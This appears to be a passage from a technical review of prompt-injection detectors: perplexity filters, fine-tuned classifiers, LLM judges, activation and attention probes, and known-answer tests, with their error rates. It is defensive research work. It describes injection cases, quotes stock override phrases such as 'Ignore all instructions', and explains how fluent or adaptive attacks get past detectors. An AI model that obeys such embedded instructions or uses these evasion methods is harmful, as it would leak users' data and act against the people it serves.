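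Malicious text can be less surprising to a language model than harmless text. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) used Llama-2-7B to measure the perplexity of clean documents and of malicious ones planted for a question-answering system to retrieve. Flagging high perplexity gave an AUC of 0.548 on a set of general questions and 0.760 on a set that required combining several facts. On financial questions the AUC was 0.197, far below chance, because the clean documents had an average perplexity of 20.1 and the malicious ones 11.4. Flagging low perplexity instead would catch more of those attacks, but it would also flag the clearest legitimate documents.

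### Fluent attacks and surprising harmless text

These failures all happen because an LLM learns to predict text that people write, and people often write instructions. "Please send the signed contract to Dana today" is predictable English whether it comes from a manager or an attacker.

A sudden change of subject does not make an injection much easier to detect by perplexity. If an email about lunch turns into a request for a contract, the first few tokens of the request may be surprising, but the rest are predictable because perplexity is calculated from the probability of each token given everything before it, including the start of the request. A better language model won't solve this, because it will also be better at predicting a well-written attack.

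Alon and Kamfonas found that harmless text can also have high perplexity, including single words, short phrases, code, mathematics, misspellings and non-English text. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports that, with GPT-2, the sentence "This film is good" has a perplexity of 137, which rises to 1,045 when the last word is misspelled as "goodd". The second score is above the best simple threshold that Alon and Kamfonas found, so a filter using that threshold would flag the misspelled sentence as an attack.

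Tables of reference numbers cause the same problem. Many models use tokens that cover up to three digits, and no model can predict three random digits with a probability better than about 0.001. The odd tokens in the worked example have the same probability, so a column of order numbers could look just like an attack string.

Perplexity filters have trouble with languages other than English, partly because of the scoring model. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026) notes that GPT-2, which was trained mostly on English, gives weaker and less stable probabilities for other languages. NVIDIA warns that its filters produce significantly more false positives on non-English text, including code. A multilingual scoring model should help with common languages, but rare ones will still have high perplexity under any model trained on little text in them. An operator could raise the threshold for such text, but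 this would also make it easier for an attacker to hide a string in it.

A second rule in NVIDIA's toolkit divides the length of the input by its perplexity and flags high values, so it catches text that is long and predictable, as many handwritten jailbreaks are. At the default setting, it detected 31 percent of jailbreaks with a false-positive rate of 7.4 percent. Many harmless prompts are also long and predictable, and a substantial number of the false positives resembled system prompts.

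### Where perplexity is still useful

Perplexity remains a good test for machine-optimised strings. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, perplexity scores from Llama-3.2-1B separated 128 such strings from real chatbot queries almost perfectly. The strings were secret inputs for identifying a model rather than attacks, but a GCG-based method had produced them. A perplexity filter can therefore block this kind of string and force attackers to write readable text. This was harder in 2023, when Jain and colleagues' optimiser struggled to produce strings that were both effective and fluent. An attacker can now have an LLM write the injection, as TAP does, which makes it fluent without extra effort.

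A token-level version can also locate the suspicious passage. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* describes a method that examines each token's probability and takes neighbouring tokens into account, since attack strings usually form a continuous run. An application could then remove the run and keep the rest of the email.

The method is better suited to text that normally varies little. *Beyond Heavy Log Curation* (2026) applies it to system logs, which are records of a computer's activity. A model trained on normal logs scores each new entry in the context of earlier ones, and a high perplexity suggests an intrusion. An LLM application might use the same approach for a tool that always returns results in a fixed format, where an English sentence would be out of place. It would be much less useful for an inbox, where normal messages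 vary widely.

The main practical advantage of a perplexity filter is that it needs no labelled attacks. Operators can take an existing model and set the threshold on a sample of their own harmless text, so nobody has to pool prompts to build the detector. The scoring model is small enough to run locally, so operators don't have to send emails to another company for scoring. If the application's main model runs on their own hardware, the filter may even be able to use the probabilities that model already computes, with little extra computation.

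Speed is less of an advantage for perplexity filters. NVIDIA measured an average of 2 to 3 seconds per prompt on a CPU and 0.12 to 0.16 seconds on a GPU. In *PVDetector*, the perplexity filter took 0.11 seconds per input on a GPU, about twice as long as either of two small trained classifiers. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) compared seven detectors, none of them based on perplexity.

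## Detection by trained classifiers

A trained classifier learns from texts that people or programs have labelled as attacks or harmless. It can respond to wording that barely affects perplexity, such as a sentence in an email that makes sense only if an AI assistant is reading it. Developers also hope it will cope with rewording better than a list of forbidden phrases. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) tested keyword rules on three public collections of attacks. The rules caught about 92 percent of injections that openly told the model to ignore its instructions, but only 35 to 45 percent of subtle indirect injections without such wording.

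The four main designs are logistic regression on an embedding, a fine-tuned text encoder, a language model acting as a judge, and a detector that measures how a model reacts to the text. They differ in cost, the training data they need, and how much of the prompt they must receive.

### Logistic regression on an embedding

The cheapest design puts a very small classifier on top of an existing embedding model. The embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, *x*. Logistic regression multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results along with a constant *b*, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

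score = 1 / (1 + exp[−(*w* · *x* + *b*)])

Here *w* is the list of weights, and *w* · *x* is the sum of the products. For example, suppose embeddings had only three numbers, training produced *w* = (2, −1, 0.5) and *b* = −1, and an email had the embedding *x* = (0.8, 0.1, 0.4). The total is 2 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 − 1 = 0.7, and the score is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.7)) = 0.668. A detector with a threshold of 0.5 flags this email, and one with a threshold of 0.9 lets it through. The email would need a total of about 2.2 to score 0.9.

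Training starts with arbitrary weights and corrects them using labelled texts. The penalty is −log(score) for an attack and −log(1 − score) for a harmless text, so the penalty for the email above would be 0.40 if it were an attack and 1.10 if it were harmless. The error is the score minus the correct answer, which is 1 for an attack and 0 for a harmless text. The program subtracts from each weight an amount proportional to the error times the matching number in *x*. If the email is harmless, the error is 0.668, and the first weight falls the most because its matching number, 0.8, is the largest.

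The score is a reliable probability that a text is an attack only if attacks are about as common in use as they were in training. Developers often train classifiers on roughly equal numbers of attacks and harmless texts. If such a classifier screens an inbox where one email in 10,000 is an attack, an email that scores 0.668 is almost certainly harmless.

With an embedding of 1,000 numbers, training has to find only 1,001 values, so it takes little time or data. Producing the embedding takes far more computation than scoring it. *Embedding-based classifiers can detect prompt injection attacks* (2024) compared logistic regression with two methods that combine many decision trees. One of these, random forest, did best, with precision and recall of about 87 percent on embeddings from OpenAI. OpenAI computes those embeddings on its own servers, so an operator who used them would send every text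 to another company. Running an open embedding model on the operator's own hardware avoids this.

The weakness of this design is that an embedding reflects a text's subject and style as well as any instruction in it. In *DataSentinel*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025) trained a small neural network on the embeddings of 500 clean news texts and 500 that contained injections. The network flagged none of the clean news texts in the test set but 73 percent of clean social media posts from a hate-speech dataset, probably because it had learned to recognise news.

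### A fine-tuned text encoder

An encoder is a language model that processes a whole text at once and outputs numbers that represent it, instead of generating more text. Unlike logistic regression, which leaves the embedding model unchanged, fine-tuning adjusts the encoder itself, so the encoder can learn to represent distinctions that a general-purpose embedding captures poorly.

*Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (Akhi, 2026) describes the procedure for DeBERTa, a Microsoft encoder that many injection detectors use. The program cuts each prompt into tokens, keeps at most 256 of them, and puts a special token at the start. The encoder's final layer produces a list of numbers *h* for that special token, which summarises the text. A new layer, whose weights are initially random, turns *h* into two numbers, one for "benign" and one for "malicious", and the larger number determines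 the label. Training then adjusts this layer and every layer of the encoder to reduce the errors. Akhi trained on 4,212 prompts, going through them twice in batches of 16, for about 530 updates. The final step is equivalent to logistic regression on *h* with a threshold of 0.5, except that training also changes *h* to suit the task.

The security company Protect AI released one of the best-known detectors of this kind. According to its *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2*, the model has 184 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The company assembled the training data from 22 public datasets and added attacks based on research papers, security competitions and user feedback. The model handles only English and does not detect jailbreaks. Protect AI also advises against running it on system prompts because it produces false positives. System prompts consist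 largely of instructions, so these false positives suggest that the model has partly learned to detect instructions in general.

The model accepts up to 512 tokens, or a few hundred words. The sample code on the model card drops any text past that limit, so an operator who copied it would never scan the end of a long email.

Meta's detector, Prompt Guard 2, has the same limit on input length. *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* recommends splitting longer texts into segments and scanning them in parallel. This covers the whole text but gives the detector more chances to make a mistake. If each segment independently had a 1 percent chance of a false alarm, a harmless document of ten segments would have a nearly 10 percent chance of at least one. Splitting can also separate an instruction from the sentences that explain it.

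Meta's Prompt Guard 2 comes in two sizes, labelled 86M and 22M. These parameter counts exclude the table that converts tokens into numbers. That table is large because it covers many languages, and including it brings the larger model to about 300 million parameters. On an A100, a data-centre GPU, the larger model classifies 512 tokens in 92 milliseconds and the smaller one in 19.

Meta trained both versions on public datasets of harmless text and attacks, on synthetic injections, and on attacks that testers had used against earlier versions. The training objective includes the usual penalty for wrong labels and an extra one for overconfident outputs on harmless prompts. Meta credits the extra penalty with a large gain in recall at a low false-positive rate. On Meta's private jailbreak benchmark, recall at a false-positive rate of 1 percent rose from 21.2 percent in the first version to 97.5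 percent in the second, although AUC rose only from 0.987 to 0.998.

Meta also narrowed what the detector targets. The first version had a separate "injection" label for text that might cause a model to follow instructions unintentionally, but the company found this "too broad to be useful". Prompt Guard 2 targets only explicit attempts to override earlier instructions. Neither Nate's note nor the EchoLeak email, as Reddy and Gujral describe it, fits that definition. An operator who relies on Prompt Guard 2 alone therefore has no protection designed for such attacks.

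### Keyword shortcuts and over-defence

Training favours any feature that separates attacks from harmless text in the examples, even if it is unrelated to the writer's purpose. If "ignore" appears in thousands of the attacks and few of the harmless texts, giving that word a large weight removes most of the errors, and the few that remain do little to make the classifier learn subtler differences. The result is over-defence, where the classifier flags harmless text because it resembles an attack.

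Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, built a dataset called NotInject to measure this. They ranked words by frequency, separately for harmless prompts and known attacks, and picked those that ranked much higher in the attacks. Three people with security expertise and an LLM, GPT-4o-mini, removed words that had no real connection with injection. GPT-4o-mini then wrote harmless prompts around the remaining trigger words. NotInject has 339 of these prompts, 113 each with one, two and three trigger words. After an automated check, Li and Liu reviewed the prompts by hand to check that they were harmless.

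Li and Liu give the example of a programmer who asks whether to ignore a warning in some code. Protect AI's model flagged the question, and most of its internal attention was on the word "ignore". They tested four open detectors, including Protect AI's and the first Prompt Guard, and all of them classified fewer than 60 percent of the NotInject prompts correctly. Every prompt in the dataset is harmless, so their false-positive rates were above 40 percent. For the same reason, a detector that never flagged anything would get a perfect score, so NotInject results are meaningful only alongside recall.

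Prompt Guard 2 does much better on NotInject, with a false-positive rate of 3.2 percent according to *Prompt Guard 2*, a page in Mozilla.ai's software documentation. The same page gives an F1 of only 0.24 on a public dataset of injections, so the narrower definition seems to weaken detection.

Li and Liu looked for shortcuts in their own detector by running every token in its vocabulary through it, one at a time. A single token cannot be an injection, so any token the detector flagged was evidence of a shortcut. They had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless prompts containing these tokens, added the prompts to the training data, and retrained the detector. Its average accuracy across ordinary harmless prompts, attacks and NotInject was over 83 percent, 30.8 percent better than the open detector in second place. The NotInject part of that average somewhat favours their method, because they wrote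 NotInject and the new training prompts with the same LLM and much the same procedure.

Over-defence can also come from a prompt's structure. In Akhi's dataset, each prompt with a document has an instruction either inside the quoted document or after it, and the instruction can be harmless or malicious in either position. A harmless instruction might be for a human reader to correct a due date or for the model to keep its answer short. A detector from the company deepset flagged 332 of the 418 harmless test prompts, including every one with a harmless instruction in or after a document. Removing the bias against words like "ignore" would not fix this, because the detector also has to learn that documents routinely contain instructions for people.

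More harmless training examples would help reduce over-defence, particularly examples from the application where the detector will run. Meta recommends fine-tuning Prompt Guard on an application's own prompts to improve accuracy and reduce false positives. For an email assistant, the most useful examples are therefore users' letters and requests, which are also some of the most private data.

### A language model as a judge

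An operator can also ask an LLM whether a text contains an injection. This needs no labelled examples, and the operator can change the rules by editing a paragraph, but each text requires an extra LLM query. Liu and colleagues measured about 1.6 seconds per query for Mistral-7B, a small open model, on an older workstation GPU. The application's own model took 15.3 seconds to perform a task, so the check added about 10 percent to the total time.

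The simplest judge receives only the suspect text. *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reproduces a prompt for such a judge, with instructions to act as Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, "with a strong security mindset". The model must treat any text that contains instructions as unsafe and remove the instructions. An assistant that used this judge would lose the manager's request to send the contract to Dana, along with much of the useful content of an ordinary inbox.

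Asking a model whether a text contains "injected" instructions works only if the model can tell which instructions were injected. When Liu and colleagues asked Mistral-7B, it flagged 89 to 100 percent of clean texts, depending on the task. Stronger models do better, and an LLM judge had the highest recall of the detectors tested on replayed attacks from the email assistant contest.

The judge in *AgentWatcher* (2026) receives the user's task, the untrusted text and the response from the application's model. Under its instructions, a response that fails to answer the task or performs an additional one is a sign of injection. The judge must report an injection even if the model ignored it, and must quote the injected passage from the untrusted text, never from the response. The application could then remove that passage and run the model again.

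Comparing the task with the response gives the judge evidence that the suspect text alone lacks. But the judge can run only after the application's model has responded, so the application has to hold back any tool call until the judge finishes. The judge is also an LLM that processes the attacker's text, so an attacker can include a passage meant to make it label the text as safe.

A developer can also fine-tune an LLM to detect prompt injection. Rai (2026), in *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines*, trained a model with about 500 million parameters to write a short reason and then a label. A larger model generated 5,233 labelled pairs, each containing a user's question and a retrieved text. A still larger model from a different family relabelled them without seeing the original labels, and the two models agreed on 95 percent. Rai trained the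 small model only on those pairs. Each classification takes about 0.3 to 0.4 seconds. The method uses no private prompts, but the small model can learn any mistakes that both larger models make.

### Detectors that measure a model's reaction

Instead of classifying the text, a detector can measure what the text does to a model. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, developed TaskTracker, which uses a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute for each token. The detector runs the protected model on the user's request alone and records the activations at the last token. It then runs the model on the request together with the retrieved text and records them again. Subtraction gives

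Δ = *h*(request and retrieved text) − *h*(request),

where *h* is the list of activations in a chosen layer. A logistic regression then scores Δ in the same way as it would score an embedding. In the main version, both runs use a template that asks the model to list the requests it is about to carry out, although the model never has to write the list. A harmless document should leave that list unchanged, while an injection should add to it.

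Abdelnabi and colleagues built the training data for TaskTracker by inserting ordinary tasks, such as trivia questions, into paragraphs from a reading-comprehension dataset. The data contains no attacks in the usual sense, but on test data that included jailbreaks and malicious requests, the AUC was at least 0.99 for each of six models. Training on 5 percent of the data, about 40,000 examples, worked nearly as well. TaskTracker is attractive for privacy because developers can build a training set from public text.

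TaskTracker adds two passes through the model but generates no text, and the logistic regression takes almost no compute. Preparation is slower, because computing activations for the full dataset took between 36 and 96 hours per model, and each model needs its own classifier. Abdelnabi and colleagues did not test whether a classifier still works after someone fine-tunes the underlying model. They suggest keeping a smaller, stable model just for detection, but that model might not process a text in the same way as the one it protects.

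Abdelnabi and colleagues count any instruction in retrieved text as a violation if the model might follow it, however harmless. To see how TaskTracker handles ordinary instructions, they asked a model to summarise real chatbot conversations, which are full of requests. They used a second version of the detector, which measures how far the model's representation of the task has moved. The average distance was 0.55 for clean paragraphs and 1.57 for attacks. The harmless conversations averaged 1.15, but this fell to 0.54 when the user's request strongly told the model to ignore instructions in the conversation. The researchers take this as evidence that TaskTracker detects the instructions a model is likely to obey. If they are right, that is more useful than detecting everything that looks like an instruction, though they say they do not know exactly what the activations capture.

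Attention provides another internal signal. When a model processes a token, components called attention heads determine how much it draws on each earlier token. *Attention Tracker* (2024) found that an injection makes certain heads shift their attention from the user's instruction to the injected one. The detector adds up those heads' attention to the user's instruction and flags the text if the total is too low. Developers identify the heads once, using synthetic attacks, and the paper reports that the same heads show this shift across several datasets. The check takes one pass through the model. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) adapts the method to agents and replaces the threshold with a small trained classifier.

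These internal signals measure different things. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) tested five of them on two open models, with 2,000 attacks per model and 1,000 harmless prompts, and calculated AUC separately for attacks that succeeded and attacks that the model resisted. On a Qwen model, Attention Tracker had an AUC of 0.95 for successful attacks and 0.69 for failed ones. PIShield, a linear classifier that uses activations to detect whether an injection is present, had an AUC of 0.64 for successful attacks and 0.90 for failed ones. The other model showed the same pattern. An operator who wants to block harmful actions would therefore prefer Attention Tracker, while a security team collecting records of attempted attacks would prefer PIShield.

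A model can represent an attack internally, and even describe it as a risk, without resisting it. Gupta and Tembey cite an experiment by Dong and colleagues on a small Qwen model. In 47 percent of the turns where a classifier detected an injection from the model's activations, the model explicitly recognised the risk but took no defensive action.

All these methods need access to the model's internals. Operators who run an open model have that access, but those who use a commercial model through an API usually get only its output.

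A known-answer test needs only the model's output. The detector gives a model an instruction such as "Repeat [secret key] once while ignoring the following text", followed by the suspect text. If the key is missing from the output, the model has probably followed an instruction in the text. The key is random so that an attacker can't tell the model to include it, as was possible with an early version that used the word HELLO.

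An operator could run the test on the protected model, but Liu and colleagues designed DataSentinel to run it on a separate one. They fine-tuned that model to be easier to hijack, because a model that obeys almost any injected instruction is a more sensitive test. If *g* is the detection model, *s* the instruction containing the key *k*, and ℓ a loss that is small when *g* outputs the key, fine-tuning minimises

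−average ℓ(*k*, *g*(*s* || contaminated text)) + β × average ℓ(*k*, *g*(*s* || clean text)).

The first term trains *g* not to repeat the key when the text contains an injection, the second trains it to repeat the key when the text is clean, and β sets the balance between them. Before each round of fine-tuning, an attacker program searches for a string that makes *g* repeat the key while the application's model still performs the injected task. Fine-tuning then trains *g* not to repeat the key on those texts either. Three rounds, using 500 news-summarisation tasks, took about three hours on one GPU, which cost $0.90 to rent.

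DataSentinel missed at most 7 percent of existing attacks and had a false-positive rate close to zero. However, the clean texts came from tasks such as grammar correction and spam detection, and were mostly single sentences, social media posts and text messages, so the results are weak evidence of how it would perform on work emails that ask their readers to do things. When the user's task and the attacker's task were both to judge the sentiment of a text, an attack adapted to the detector escaped 87 percent of the time. The attacker only needed to change the answer to the existing task, and DataSentinel can't check that answer because it never receives the user's task.

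### Why context helps, and what it exposes

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, gives an example that no detector can judge from the suspect text alone. A user asks an agent for the details of a laptop, and the agent calls a shopping tool. The tool's result contains a polite request to fetch the user's recent search history and email it to someone. The same request would be legitimate if the user had typed it. A detector that receives only the request must give it the same score in both cases, so it will get one of them wrong at any threshold, however well it is trained.

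*ARGUS* (2026) defines an attack in terms of this dependence. Let *q* be the user's request and *C* everything the agent has read so far, including documents, tool results, stored notes and messages from other agents. The correct next action is a function of both, *a* = π(*q*, *C*). An attacker adds text to one item in *C*, and the attack succeeds if the agent's next action is no longer equivalent to *a*. The detector therefore takes both *q* and the altered *C* as inputs, and releases or blocks the action before the agent carries it out.

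Many attacks are easier to detect than this. An email that tells an AI to disregard its instructions is suspicious whatever the user asked for, and nearly all the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found on public web pages were of that kind. A detector that sees only the suspect text is still useful against these attacks, but it fails when an attacker writes what a colleague or supplier might write, as *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* found with its professionally worded emails.

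Rai tested the value of context with 120 pairs of texts. Each pair shared a sentence that was harmless in one text and malicious in the other. "Delete all previous output", for example, is harmless in a disk utility's manual but malicious in a news item that an assistant has retrieved. Rai's detector, which received the user's question and the retrieved text, labelled both texts correctly in 75 percent of pairs. Protect AI's model, which received only the retrieved text, did so in 54 percent.

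Some of that difference comes from training, since the same model generated Rai's training and test data. The surrounding text also differed within each pair, so the user's question was not the only clue. In a separate test, Rai hid one input at a time. Recall fell to zero without the retrieved text, while the user's question mainly reduced false positives. This benefit is smaller than the headline comparison suggests, but false positives are the main obstacle to using these detectors on real traffic. Extra context can also cause errors. Rai cites a study by She and colleagues in which adding harmless retrieved documents changed the verdicts of Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, in about 8 to 11 percent of cases.

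The operator's instructions are useful context too. Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025), in *PromptShield*, trained a detector on the application's prompt joined to the data it processes. They treat ordinary chatbot messages as harmless, reasoning that there is no application to subvert and that users are unlikely to attack themselves. A company that screens all traffic to its models has to avoid false alarms on these messages, which greatly outnumber attacks. But a chatbot message can contain an attack if the user pastes in a contract with hidden instructions. To catch it, a detector would need to know which part of the message the user wrote.

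A detector that judges context well therefore has to receive more of the prompt:

| Detector | What it receives |
|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | Up to 512 tokens of the suspect text |
| DataSentinel | The suspect text and a random key |
| PromptShield | The application's prompt and the data |
| Rai's detector | The user's question and the retrieved text |
| TaskTracker | The user's request and the retrieved text, inside the model |
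| The judge in *AgentWatcher* | The task, the untrusted text and the model's response |
| A detector as defined in *ARGUS* | The user's request and everything the agent has read so far |

If Prompt Guard 2 runs on another company's server, that company receives the text being checked, such as an email from a stranger. A detector like the one *ARGUS* defines would also send it the user's request, the other documents the agent consulted, and any notes the agent had kept from earlier conversations. A request to summarise messages from an oncologist, for instance, is revealing even if the messages say little.

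Training has the same problem. A detector that looks for attack phrases can be trained on a collection of them, but one that judges whether an instruction fits the user's request needs examples that contain both, and the most realistic ones are complete prompts from real users. Rai's training data and TaskTracker's avoid this by combining synthetic or public requests with synthetic or public documents. When the operator hosts the model, TaskTracker can also use the user's request and the retrieved text without sending a copy to anyone else, because the model has to process both anyway.

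## How accurate detectors are outside their training data

When attacks are rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false. Suppose an application receives a million inputs, 1,000 of which contain an attack, and its detector has a recall of 95 percent and a false-positive rate of 1 percent. The detector flags 950 attacks and 9,990 harmless inputs, so under 9 percent of its alarms are real. With a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, it would flag 999 harmless inputs, and about half of its alarms would be real.

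The general relationship is simplest as a ratio:

real alarms / false alarms = (attacks / harmless inputs) × (recall / false-positive rate)

If attacks become ten times rarer, the false-positive rate has to fall to about a tenth for the same proportion of alarms to be real. Better recall can't compensate, because it can rise only from 95 to 100 percent. In the same million inputs, a detector that caught half of the attacks but had a false-positive rate of 0.01 percent would raise 500 real alarms and about 100 false ones. An operator who blocks whatever the detector flags might well prefer this detector.

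Attacks may also be much rarer than one in 1,000. Khodayari and colleagues found injections on about eight web pages in every million. At that rate, a detector with 95 percent recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent would raise about 130 false alarms for each injection it caught. An inbox that someone is targeting would have a higher rate of attacks, at least for a while.

### Recall at very low false-positive rates

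Jacob and colleagues designed *PromptShield*, a benchmark and detector, around this problem. They choose an acceptable false-positive rate and find the threshold that produces it, instead of flagging every text that scores above 0.5. They then compare detectors by recall at that rate.

They tested on datasets they had not used for training. The attacks in the test data also used different linking phrases, such as "Oh, never mind" where the training data had "Ignore all instructions". The table gives results for two sizes of their detector and three earlier ones.

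| Detector | AUC | Recall at 1% false positives | Recall at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptShield, 8 billion parameters | 0.998 | 94.8% | 65.3% |
| PromptShield, 184 million parameters | 0.976 | 43.2% | 31.5% |
| Prompt Guard, first version | 0.874 | 12.8% | 9.4% |
| InjecGuard | 0.765 | 20.4% | 6.6% |
| Protect AI, second version | 0.705 | 2.0% | 0% |

AUC is a poor guide to these differences. Prompt Guard has a much higher AUC than InjecGuard but catches fewer attacks at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. AUC is also a poor guide to the effect of more training data. With 1,000 training examples, the large PromptShield detector already had an AUC of 0.981, but its recall at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent was 28.1 percent. Recall rose to 60.1 percent with 5,000 examples, so most of the improvement came well before the full 20,000.

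In the example of a million inputs, the large detector would catch 653 attacks and raise 999 false alarms, so about 40 percent of its alarms would be real. That is far better than the alternatives in the table, but probably optimistic. Jacob and colleagues set the thresholds on the test data, and write that they should have used separate validation data. An operator has to set the threshold before the real traffic arrives, and the false-positive rate on that traffic may differ. The test set also has only about 24,000 items, so a rate of 0.1 percent corresponds to at most 24 false alarms. And many of the attacks in both the training and test data come from the same four templates, including the fake completion.

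A developer's own figures can overstate how well a detector works on other data. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, Meta reported a recall of 71 percent for Prompt Guard, but its recall on the PromptShield test data was 12.8 percent.

Building one detector for all of a model provider's traffic is also harder than building one for a single application. When Jacob and colleagues added ordinary chatbot conversations to the training data, their detector raised fewer false alarms on chats, but its recall on application data at the strictest threshold fell from 70.9 to 53.7 percent.

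### Holding out whole datasets

Researchers often test classifiers by cross-validation. They divide their data into, say, five parts, train on four, test on the remaining one, and repeat until they have tested on every part. If the data comes from several sources, each source usually appears in both the training and test parts. The test therefore measures how well a detector classifies new examples from familiar sources, which is an easier task than the one it faces in use.

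Fomin measured how much worse detectors perform on datasets they weren't trained on. Fomin trained simple classifiers on a language model's activations, using 18 datasets with 105,000 samples, 47 percent of them malicious. With Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation but fell to 0.912 when Fomin held out one whole dataset at a time and trained on the rest. This means the chance that a random attack scores below a random harmless input rose from about 0.4 percent to nearly 9 percent. For the three other models in the main comparison, AUC fell by between 0.080 and 0.165.

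Fomin thinks this happens because the classifiers partly learn to recognise which dataset a text came from. Many of the datasets contain only attacks or only harmless text, so a classifier can label text from them correctly just by recognising the source. The source is easy to recognise, since another classifier trained on the same activations identified the correct dataset 89 percent of the time.

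The Enron dataset is a collection of real corporate email. When the training data included other Enron emails, the classifier flagged 0.8 percent of the harmless Enron emails in the test set. When Fomin held out the whole dataset from training, the classifier flagged 17.4 percent. An operator whose users write unlike anyone in the training data should expect a false positive rate closer to 17.4 percent.

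Dataset recognition may not fully explain the gap. Fomin identified 14 features that seemed to depend on particular datasets, but removing them changed the AUC by only 0.001, and Fomin does not claim that such features cause the gap. Accuracy also fell by an average of 12.5 percentage points on five datasets that mix attacks with harmless text, where recognising the dataset is not enough to determine the label. The pooled AUC also combines scores from separately trained classifiers, which may not be on quite the same scale. Fomin tried seven standard remedies for the gap, and the best raised accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points.

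Akhi found a similar gap by holding out types of attack. A fine-tuned encoder scored 100 percent on a random tenth of the training pool, but 75.5 percent on a test set where most attacks were of types absent from its training data. These types included encoded instructions and instructions split into pieces. Adding 24 examples of those two types to the training data raised accuracy on a test of them from 66.7 to 96.5 percent.

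Akhi also wrote harmless requests in encoded form, and adding those 24 examples raised the share that the classifier flagged from 8 to 91 percent. The classifier had learned to treat encoded text as an attack because its training data had no harmless encoded text. A developer who adds a new kind of attack to the training data therefore needs to add harmless text in the same form.

Ready-made detectors can miss most indirect injections or flag most harmless inputs. Fomin tested two detectors fine-tuned from the same encoder, DeBERTa. Protect AI's detector flagged 4.2 percent of harmless inputs but caught only 8 percent of indirect injections. Deepset's caught more than 99.9 percent of indirect injections but flagged 82.4 percent of harmless inputs. The first would give an email assistant little protection, and the second would make it almost unusable.

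An LLM judge can show the same range of behaviour without retraining. Fomin gave Llama-3.1-8B four sets of instructions for detecting attacks. With the plainest, it caught 11 percent of indirect injections and flagged 1.4 percent of harmless inputs. With three worked examples, it caught 46 percent and flagged 3.5 percent. When the instructions cast the model as a security analyst, it caught 93 percent but flagged 18.9 percent of harmless inputs, and in one dataset it flagged 91 percent of harmless emails. This is a small model, and stronger judges are more accurate, but operators should still remeasure both error rates after rewriting a judge's instructions.

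### Harmless prompts about security

Most of the evidence so far concerns attacks that detectors miss. Shire and Kim built PIDS-Bench to also examine false alarms, which are easy to overlook when results are reported as F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision depends on how common attacks are, and just over half of the inputs in the main PIDS-Bench test set are attacks. On that set, a fine-tuned DeBERTa encoder had an F1 of 0.988 and flagged 1.2 percent of harmless inputs. If only one input in 1,000 were an attack, about 7 percent of the encoder's alarms would be real.

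Shire and Kim then tested the detector on 872 harmless prompts from three public collections of instructions and chatbot conversations. They chose prompts on subjects such as security, system prompts and the behaviour of AI models. The detector flagged 31 percent of them. A smaller encoder, with an F1 of 0.983, flagged 46 percent.

Shire and Kim could not fix this by adjusting the threshold. No threshold gave both an F1 of at least 0.95 on the main test set and a false-positive rate of at most 10 percent on the public security-related prompts. They tried thresholds from 0 to 1 for three kinds of detector and repeated the training five times with different random seeds. The lowest false-positive rate that DeBERTa could reach while keeping its F1 above 0.95 was 23 percent on average.

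In one training run, DeBERTa gave 32 percent of a larger set of harmless security-related prompts a score of at least 0.9, so a threshold high enough to let those prompts through would also let through too many attacks. The simplest of the three detectors, which counts words and short phrases, gives large weights to terms such as "disregard" and "hidden". It gave a score of 0.85 to a request for help writing a system prompt that would resist hijacking, which is the kind of prompt people write when they are trying to defend an application.

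Shire and Kim also added 419 harmless prompts about security to the training data. On a separate set of 600 similar prompts they had written for testing, DeBERTa's false-positive rate fell from 48 percent to 0.1 percent. On the prompts from public sources, it barely changed, from 31.4 to 31.0 percent. The detector had learned to accept the style of the added examples, which barely helped with prompts written by other people. They did not test whether training on prompts more like the public ones would help, though that possible improvement is one of the main reasons an operator might want to pool real prompts.

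Shire and Kim deliberately chose difficult prompts, so these false-positive rates are not estimates for ordinary traffic. Such prompts may be rare for a shop's chatbot but common for a security company's assistant. The subject of the text can cause errors in other applications too. The smaller encoder caught only 44 percent of attacks phrased in programming terms. It also flagged about a quarter of harmless texts from the European Court of Human Rights, though that figure varied widely between training runs.

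### Web pages and languages

Chen and colleagues designed BrowseSafe++ to prevent detectors from scoring well by recognising where a text came from. It contains 38,675 pairs of web pages that are the same except that one page in each pair contains an injection. Each kind of site appears equally often with and without an attack, so a detector can't improve its score by recognising news sites or online forums.

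GPT-6 Astra had the best F1 of the general-purpose models on these pages, about 0.91 to 0.92, but it flagged 14 to 15 percent of the harmless ones. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged only 4 to 5 percent, but its F1 was lower, between 0.84 and 0.87. Chen and colleagues' own detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, did better than both with just 0.8 billion parameters. On pages in HTML, the code a browser receives, it had an F1 of 0.98 and flagged 1.4 percent of harmless pages.

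BrowseSafe-Guard was less accurate when it received the same pages in Markdown, a plainer text format that many agents use. Its F1 was 0.93 and its false-positive rate was 7.4 percent. A stricter threshold reduced the false-positive rate to 0.9 percent but also lowered F1 to 0.91. An operator who changes the format in which an agent reads web pages therefore needs to test the detector again.

BrowseSafe-Guard also had an advantage over the general-purpose models, because Chen and colleagues trained it on 29,500 pairs made by the same process as the test pairs. To protect privacy, they had language models rewrite the text around each injection, so the harmless text in the training and test pages was also produced the same way. The pairing prevents a detector from using signs of this rewriting to tell attacks from harmless pages, but the results may still not apply to pages from other sources.

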